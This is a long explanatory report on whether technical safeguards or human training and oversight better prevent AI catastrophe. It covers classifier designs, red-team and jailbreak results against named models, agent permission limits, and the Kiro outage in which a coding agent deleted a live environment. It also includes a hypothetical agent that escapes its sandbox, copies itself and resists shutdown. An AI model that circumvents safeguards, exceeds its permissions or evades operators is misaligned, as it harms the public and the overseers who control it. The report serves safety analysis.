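# Can technical safeguards alone prevent an AI catastrophe, or does prevention depend on how people are trained to use AI?

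## The question and its terms

General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that can write text and computer code, answer expert questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment involving more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. The abilities that make these systems useful also worry researchers and governments, because a system that writes software can also write malware, and one that summarises the scientific literature can help somebody plan an attack.

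People disagree about whether technical safeguards alone can prevent an AI catastrophe. Some would rely on software that refuses dangerous requests, has no access to anything it could wreck, and halts when something goes wrong. Others emphasize the people and institutions that use the software, including their training, their procedures, and how much they trust it.

### Safeguards, makers and deployers

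A technical safeguard, or code safeguard, is a protection that software or hardware enforces without anyone deciding to apply it at that moment. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow anthrax, a permission setting that keeps an AI out of the payroll database, and a classifier, which is a separate model that blocks or flags requests or answers it classifies as dangerous.

A human safeguard works through what people know, what they are instructed to do, or what they decide. Examples include training, written procedures and supervision. A common form is the human in the loop, a person who must approve or can stop an automated system's actions. The best-known weakness of this safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants.

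Posture is also a human safeguard, though a less familiar one. It is an organisation's settled attitude to a tool, meaning how far its people trust the tool by default and who, if anyone, must approve its output before it is used. Two hospitals could buy the same prescribing software, send their staff on the same course, and differ only in posture. One sends the software's suggested dose to the ward unless somebody objects, while the other sends nothing until a pharmacist signs.

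Many real protections fall into more than one category. If the second hospital's software locks each prescription until it is signed, the lock is technical, the pharmacist's reading of the prescription is human, and management's decision to keep the lock on is posture.

A maker is an organisation that develops an AI system, and a deployer is one that puts it to use. For example, OpenAI is the maker of ChatGPT, and a bank whose clerks draft letters with it is a deployer. One company can be both. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, instead of only answering. This matters for safety because an agent's mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any given time.

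### What counts as a catastrophe

People use "catastrophe" for anything from a billion-dollar loss to human extinction, and the answer may well depend on the scale of the harm.

A catastrophe here means harm at least on the scale of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This threshold comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, but the case did not specify how much harm was severe. The reviewers held that nobody can review such a claim without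 a number, so they set the threshold using a New York statute and the harm scale of Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

Three past events, none of them an AI disaster, show where the threshold lies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack was a catastrophe by casualties, though not by deaths. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that this cost the British economy alone up to £2.3 billion, which is well over the threshold. In 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost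 the firm over $460 million, which is below the threshold.

Lawmakers have adopted a similar definition. California's frontier AI act, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York has since adopted the same definition, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses $1.4 billion, the highest economic threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 US government risk assessment.

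Other definitions set a much higher threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still describes that document as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population. Some authors mean human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological extinction from irreversible collapse and from a permanent loss of human power, while Hendrycks and colleagues use "existential" for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. The world's population is more than a hundred million times California's threshold of 50 people, so two people who disagree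 about whether code can prevent "catastrophe" may only be using the word differently.

A low threshold for catastrophe makes it harder to argue that technical safeguards are enough, because they would have to prevent more kinds of event. It also makes the claim easier to check, since there are records of past billion-dollar accidents but no past case of human extinction to study. The words "single incident" exclude an important kind of harm that builds slowly, such as a gradual shift of decisions from people to machines.

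### Two meanings of "alone"

Technical safeguards might work alone in either of two senses. They might work without anyone needing to approve the system's actions, monitor it or shut it down once it is running, which this report calls unattended protection. Or they might prevent harm even when the user is untrained, careless or hostile, which this report calls user-proof protection.

A protection can easily have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a maker employs a night shift to read flagged conversations and close the accounts of people who seem to be building a weapon. This protection is user-proof, since no user has to do anything right, but it is not unattended. Now suppose an engineer at a water company spends a month deciding what an agent may access, then lets it run with nobody watching. This protection is unattended, but it depends entirely on the competence of one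 person at the deployer.

Google DeepMind's research plan for very capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), proposes to keep bad actors away from dangerous abilities by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting access to vetted groups. These safeguards are user-proof, at least where the user is hostile, because none of them depends on the user being careful. But somebody has to do the vetting, and the monitoring can include people who audit outputs by hand.

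Both readings of "alone" allow for human involvement. People write the code, choose what the classifier should block, set the permissions and decide when to release the product. If "alone" meant that no person contributed at any stage, the answer would trivially be no.

### Three routes to catastrophe

For any disaster in which an AI takes part, it helps to ask whether the person using the AI wants to prevent the harm and whether the AI does what that person asks.

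Misuse is harm that a user intends and the AI helps cause. For example, a man with a grudge against his city asks a chatbot to help him make and spread a pathogen, and it gives him a plan he could not have worked out himself. The AI is dangerous in this case because it does what the user asks.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by an error by the AI, its user or both. For example, a pharmacist at a large hospital chain asks an agent to convert the dosing tables to a new format. The agent drops a decimal point for one drug, she checks only the first page before approving the rest, and by morning 300 hospitals are giving ten times the right dose. She wants to prevent the harm, and the AI is following her instructions, but badly. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes of this kind out of their plan. They expect severe harm from them to be much less likely than from hostile users or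 hostile AI, because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. They concede that this is partly because they set a very high threshold for "severe". Their argument is weaker if the threshold is a billion dollars in damage, because the CrowdStrike update was a mistake and exceeded that amount.

Loss of control is harm from an AI that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop. For example, a laboratory might tell an agent to raise its score on a test. The agent breaks out of its test environment, copies itself onto outside servers and takes over a payment network to get more computing power. It keeps running after the staff cancel its passwords. The staff want to prevent the harm, but the agent does not follow their instructions.

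Definitions of this last route differ. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to reach that point. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower bar, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* grades events as deviations, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It reports that 2026 brought the first series of bounded incidents in the real world, all from AI companies' internal use of their own systems. The February judgement may still hold for strict loss of control, but it is no longer a reason to treat the whole route as hypothetical.

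In the fourth combination of answers to the two questions, the user wants the harm and the AI does not follow. Often this is just the AI refusing as intended. An AI that faithfully does whatever its user asks is less likely to slip out of control but more useful to a poisoner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI (making it act on human goals) plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some techniques could in principle avoid this.

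A real case can involve more than one route. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They also list structural risks, which arise when many people, firms and systems interact and no single one is at fault. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise count competitive races and organisational failings among the sources of catastrophe. For harm from a single incident, these are better seen as pressures that lead to one of the three routes. For example, a firm in a race may release an agent too early, but the resulting harm would still occur through misuse, an accident or a loss of control.

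### The two positions

The case for relying on technical safeguards starts with the number of users. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, no course will ever reach them all, and one determined poisoner is enough to cause a catastrophe. Training would not stop him, because he intends the harm. A blocked permission, like a fuse, works whether or not the user understands it, and it works the same way on every request. Human oversight is less consistent. Barrett and colleagues list the ways it fails: automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure, manipulation by the AI's own outputs, and more output than anyone can read. The volume is already large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a company figure that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. Supervision also gets harder as the system's abilities exceed the supervisor's, which is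 why Shah and colleagues do not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems and plan to use AI for oversight as well. On this view, if people cannot keep up with the system they supervise, the protection has to be built into the system.

The case for relying on people begins with the limits of foresight. Every filter and permission reflects what its designers expected, and someone at the organisation deploying the AI can usually grant an exception, widen the permission or switch the safeguard off. A filter has nothing to detect in an innocent request that leads to disaster. The person most likely to notice the danger knows the hospital ward or power plant and has learned when to distrust what the screen shows. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures both went through authorised channels, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that the important factors were access to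 a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls. Hendrycks and colleagues class Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger shuttle as organisational accidents. People must also decide whether to use an AI in running the power grid at all, and no safeguard inside the AI makes that decision. Aviation and nuclear power never treat product testing as sufficient on its own, and California's act requires large AI makers to publish "technical and organizational protocols". Even Shah and colleagues, in a paper devoted to technical methods, call such methods "only half of the picture", with governance as the other half.

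## Safeguards against users who intend harm

The case for technical safeguards is strongest when the user intends harm. Suppose a man with a grudge against his city asks a leading chatbot for help growing and spreading a pathogen. His request may meet five layers of protection, though not every developer has all of them: a check on his account, a classifier on the request, the model's own trained refusal, a classifier on the answer, and a later review of suspicious accounts.

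### One request through five layers

A user who intends harm needs little more than an email address or a phone number to open an ordinary account, so the account check barely slows him. The check matters more once the company has some reason to distrust him. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A flagged user can lose help with dual-use work, which could serve medicine as well as weapons, that an unflagged user would still get. This can also happen to users flagged by mistake.

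The request then goes to a classifier. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its version constitutional classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a written list of what the system may and may not discuss. A language model uses the list to generate many invented conversations, some acceptable and some not, and Anthropic trains a smaller model to tell them apart. The smaller model then scores each request, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more people who intend harm, such as poisoners, but also more legitimate users, such as pharmacology students. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the successors, reports that the first published version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computation required.

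If the classifier passes the request, the model itself may still refuse. The maker trains it to do this by showing it dangerous requests paired with the desired responses and adjusting its weights until refusal becomes likely. Because the model learns from examples, it can refuse wordings that nobody at the company thought of, but nobody can list in advance where it will fail. A jailbreak is any technique for getting a model to give help that its maker has forbidden. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, the company reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Stricter training normally makes a model refuse more harmless requests too, but OpenAI claims its tests show that Astra refuses fewer of these than Sol.

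If a request looks innocent and the model begins to answer, a classifier that checks the answer can still cut it off partway. In Anthropic's older design, this classifier checked only the answer, which may look harmless without the question. The newer design repeatedly scores the request and answer together as the model writes. In testing, this roughly halved the rate of serious failures but cost 50% more to run.

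Anthropic then brought the cost down by sorting the traffic. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes, scores every exchange at almost no extra cost. The system averages the probe's scores over a stretch of text, so that one alarming word does not end a conversation about food poisoning. Only if the score passes a threshold does the exchange go to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two:

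final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beats either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
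|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, request and answer scored separately | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Answer scored together with the request | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reported fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the new design's improvement. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The cost saving is much more impressive and may matter more for safety, because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to leave a cheap filter switched on.

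The last layer of protection operates after a conversation has ended. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" among its protections, which means searching past activity for signs of abuse and acting against the people responsible. By then the user already has the model's answer. There may still be time to prevent a biological attack, which would take weeks or months of laboratory work to prepare, but a hacker may need only a few hours.

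### What a good filter leaves for people to do

Even a very accurate filter produces many false alarms when almost all requests are harmless. Suppose users send 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the false-alarm rate is of the same order as Anthropic's.

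The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,900 harmless ones, or about 100,000. Only about one flag in 1,050 is for a harmful request. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours, or one working day for about a thousand people. Halving the false alarms would still leave only about one harmful request in every 530 flags.

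An AI developer can avoid having people read flagged requests by letting the software refuse them all automatically. This is reasonable for a single answer, because most of the 100,000 people who get an unhelpful reply rephrase or move on. But the developer cannot sensibly close all 100,000 accounts or report their owners to the police. Someone has to decide which users deserve that, and if nobody does, the 95 would-be attackers can try again.

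If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But he also triggers about a dozen flags, whereas an ordinary user who sends 14 requests has about a 1.4% chance of triggering even one. Reviewers can therefore set aside most flagged accounts by sorting them by number of flags.

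A filter's false alarms are not spread evenly across users. A vaccine researcher may set it off every working day, and her account will then look rather like an attacker's. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know who she is and where she works, and neither fact is in the text of her requests.

### How long the layers hold

Anthropic tests its classifiers by paying outsiders to attack them. The testers look for a universal jailbreak, which is a method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final design in the table, and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. A weakness counted as serious if it let testers get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

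This is a good result, but a rate based on a single failure is uncertain. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

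The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the time experts needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The institute expects novices to need far longer, at least where no working jailbreak is already public.

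That comparison shows safeguards at their best, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found most models much easier to break on other topics, and basic, widely available methods worked on some recent systems. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

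Results from 2026 are consistent with this. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026, the institute announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may soon be a poor measure of how hard a system is to break.

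FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the difficulty in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested and $24 for cyber alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably do better.

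An attacker refused by one chatbot can open an account with another. The attacker's chances therefore depend on which capable model within reach has the weakest safeguards, and Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing do not prevent misuse of Grok. FAR.AI argues that the gap is fixable, since every weakness it found has a known defence that some competitor already uses. If that is right, the weak safeguards result from decisions by the companies that make the models, and more care by users or deployers would not fix them.

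Attacks that get past a model's safeguards may also make its answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two kinds of attack, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. But the loss of accuracy varies by attack, so it would be unwise to count on it. The British institute reports that its own jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

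### Models that anyone can download

This section has so far assumed that the maker runs the model on its own computers. Some makers publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. These open-weight models are useful to researchers, small companies and anyone who does not want to send confidential data to a supplier. However, an attacker who runs one also controls its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, that whoever runs the model can leave out the classifiers, and that the maker cannot repair a weakness once it has released the weights. The account check and the later review, two of the five layers, are also lost.

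One protection that might still work after a model is downloaded is for its maker to remove dangerous material from the training data. The model may then never learn the dangerous skill, so it would not need a refusal that users could remove. The institute mentions early evidence that this can work without damaging the model's harmless abilities, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice.

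According to external data that the institute cites, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. The gap had narrowed over the previous two years, and it may differ between skills. It roughly limits how long a closed model's classifiers can keep a dangerous ability from people who intend harm. If a closed model gains such an ability in January, a determined person may be able to download a model with a comparable ability and no working safeguards by the end of the year.

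The institute accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but defends them because they give defenders time to prepare. It calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn that an ability is coming and when attackers can easily use it. This is a sensible way to value a safeguard that must eventually fail, but the benefit then depends on how people use the extra months. Software companies can repair the flaws that a model has found, and governments can stock vaccines. If they do neither, the safeguard only delays the attack.

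The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has built a similar idea into a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do anyway, how many kinds of attack it covers, and how easy it is to find and to use. Added ability counts most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on that measure. The same jailbreak can therefore be rated less serious once better models become available elsewhere.

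### How much a novice gains from the answer

A harmful request that gets past safeguards can lead to a catastrophe only if the answer helps the user. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. That standard is cautious, and the tests mostly measured what the models knew rather than whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into laboratory work.

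Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory near Boston. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

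Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

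The trial is fair evidence against an enormous effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners can learn much of what they lack more easily by watching than by reading.

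The British institute, however, found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. This does not contradict the trial, because a plan is easier to improve than laboratory skill. But the institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and performance in the cell-growing task and did not find it.

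The trial also mostly predated GPT-5, which became available only in its last weeks, and the leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is a reason to doubt that a 2025 chatbot could give a malicious beginner a virologist's skills, but it doesn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain.

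### Measures aimed at people other than the attacker

Training gives people knowledge they lack or habits they are willing to adopt, so it cannot stop someone who intends harm, and it might even help them. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of instruction in using AI, and they suspect that participants with more prompting skill would have got more out of the models.

This argument against relying on user training seems right, but people as well as software can stop misuse. An attacker usually needs something from people who do not share his aims, such as an account, a piece of DNA or a key to the laboratory. Those people want to prevent the harm, and training and procedures can help them do so.

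One such group decides who gets the strongest capabilities. Filters that stop hackers also hinder defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user intends harm, because a defender testing her own bank's systems may ask exactly what a thief would ask. OpenAI has responded by treating users differently according to who they are. In February 2026 it began to offer automated identity checks that reduce needless refusals in security work, with more permissive models for a few partner organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of access for approved defenders that August. When Astra followed in September, the version on general sale blocked offensive hacking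 work, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, while vetted defenders could apply for more access.

The lower tier gives customers only slightly more access to high-risk answers than the standard model. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, published by it-daily, reports that on a test of high-risk requests, such as ways to get past a login, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% and the lower-tier version about 2%. An older model that OpenAI had built for security specialists answered 57.3%. To get into either tier, a customer must prove their identity, secure their account, accept continuous monitoring and sign a binding agreement. OpenAI says it also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely.

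Software enforces the access tier, but a person has to judge whether a small security firm is what it claims to be. Vetting protects the public even from an attacker skilled at manipulating models with prompts, because he can't reach the more permissive model without approval. It fails if he deceives the reviewer, steals an approved account, or starts misusing the model after approval, which is why account security and monitoring are also needed.

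Companies that make DNA to order can also stop an attacker by screening orders, which means comparing each one with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Software can do the comparing, but a person must decide whether a university's order for part of a toxin gene is legitimate. Screening works whether the plan came from Claude, a textbook or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. As with chatbots, however, an attacker can look for a supplier that lacks the safeguard. The biology trial did not test how much screening helps, because Hong and colleagues supplied the DNA fragments themselves and left acquiring materials out of the experiment.

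An attacker who already works in a laboratory may not need to order anything. The usual protections against such an attacker are background checks, locked stores that two people must open together, and colleagues who know whom to tell when something seems wrong. AI companies need similar checks on their own staff. The classifiers in the biology trial were off for a legitimate purpose, but an employee with the authority to switch them off could also do so for a friend, without needing a jailbreak.

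## Limits on what an AI agent can do

Because an agent acts by itself, its maker or deployer can limit its actions as well as its answers. They can restrict which files it may change, which computers it can reach, and which steps it can take without a person's approval. These limits can work even when the agent makes a bad decision. They matter most for accidents and loss of control, where the user wants to prevent the harm.

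### How software checks each action

An agent is a language model inside an ordinary program called a harness. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a command line, and specifies the action. The harness checks the request against its rules, then runs the action, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves. It returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request. A long task can take thousands of these rounds.

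Take the pharmacist whose agent drops a decimal point while converting dosing tables. Her hospital chain could have set rules like these:

| Action the agent proposes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current dosing table | Agent may read all tables | Runs |
| Save the converted table as a test copy | Agent may write to the test folder | Runs |
| Replace the table that the wards use | A second pharmacist must approve | Waits |
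| Delete the old table | Agent may never delete | Blocked |

The wrong dose would still appear in the test copy. To reach 300 hospitals, it would also have to get past a second pharmacist.

Besides the harness, account permissions limit what an agent can do. An agent works through an account on a computer system, and that system rejects any command the account lacks permission for, whoever sent it. An agent with loose rules can't delete anything through a read-only account, but through an administrator's account it can delete whatever the administrator could.

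Neither check tests whether an action is wise. The command to delete an abandoned test database may differ by one word from the command to delete the payroll database, so whoever writes the rules has to know in advance which databases to protect. Some makers therefore add a second model as a reviewer. OpenAI offers this as an "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding agent. Before Codex takes an action that needs elevated permissions, another model examines it and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Such a reviewer can catch actions that nobody thought to forbid, but it also makes mistakes, as chatbot classifiers do. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall calls AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

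### Containing a mistake

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. A perfectly sealed sandbox would be safe but often useless, because most software tasks require the agent to install something or look something up. Engineers therefore leave openings, and a single poorly secured opening can defeat the isolation.

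Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. It is standard advice in computer security, but it is inconvenient to follow. An engineer who lacks one permission on a Friday evening has to find somebody to grant it. In cloud computing, the easiest way to avoid such delays is to give the account a broad role, a named bundle of permissions, that covers everything. The extra permissions may then sit unused for years, and nothing draws attention to them.

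Engineers can also make actions reversible. A system can keep old versions of every file, hold deleted data for a month before erasing it, or apply a change to one hospital before the rest. A mistake then takes an afternoon to repair. These measures work well for data but badly for actions that affect the world outside the system, such as making a payment, sending an email or giving an injection.

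The last common limit is two-person approval. The software records who proposed a change and refuses to run it until somebody else with the right authority approves. It can't ensure that the second person reads the change, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading. If an agent works under an engineer's account and that engineer counts as the second person, the software will accept a change that only one human has seen.

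### The Kiro outage

Amazon met several of these problems at once in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at its cloud division, AWS, had let the division's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and that the agent had opted to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. Nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS would normally require a second person's approval. A senior employee described this outage and another as small but "entirely foreseeable".

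Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and that the same could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. No customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

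The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether there was a second outage and what to call the cause of the first. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved, though it called this a coincidence. As TechTarget notes, it neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, and its published statement gives no duration. By either account the event was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but it is useful here because both sides describe the same failure, which is that the agent had permission to do what it did.

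Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder reports that Amazon also added staff training. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents as well as engineers.

Amazon had more incidents in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder. Both times, Amazon responded to a failure involving an AI tool by requiring review by another person.

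### Was it user error?

Amazon's defence is partly right. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same deletion by hand, and properly restricted permissions would have stopped both the engineer and the agent.

An AI agent, unlike an ordinary tool, chooses which commands to run. An engineer who types a command to delete an environment knows that she is deleting it. If she asks an agent to fix a fault and it deletes the environment, she did not choose that step and may not have foreseen it. Overly broad permissions are therefore more dangerous when an agent holds them. For years, hundreds of engineers might hold a delete permission they do not need without causing harm, because none of them would think of using it. Their record does not show that the permission is safe to give to an agent that considers every permitted way to fix a fault.

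The reply has limits, because ordinary automation also acts without anyone choosing each command. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But programmers write such software in advance, so colleagues can read and test it before it runs. An agent composes its plan during the job, so people can review a step only just before it happens, which is when Kiro's default request for authorisation and the second engineer's approval would have applied.

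Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but whoever grants a permission has to consider the worst thing its holder might plausibly do with it, as well as how often the holder makes mistakes.

The "user error" explanation is correct about which limit failed, but it doesn't explain why one engineer's role was enough to cause an outage. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI, unless a colleague has reviewed them. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80% of its engineers to use Kiro weekly, which must have created more opportunities for overly broad permissions to cause problems. Amazon's remedy also went beyond fixing the one misconfigured role, which would have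 been enough if that role were the whole problem.

There is also some evidence that leaving review to individual habit doesn't work. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is wide, and developers who already distrust the code probably don't need training to distrust it. A system that rejects unreviewed changes would do more than such training for the roughly half who don't always check.

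### The Therac-25

Long before AI agents existed, engineers learned that it matters where they place a limit. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

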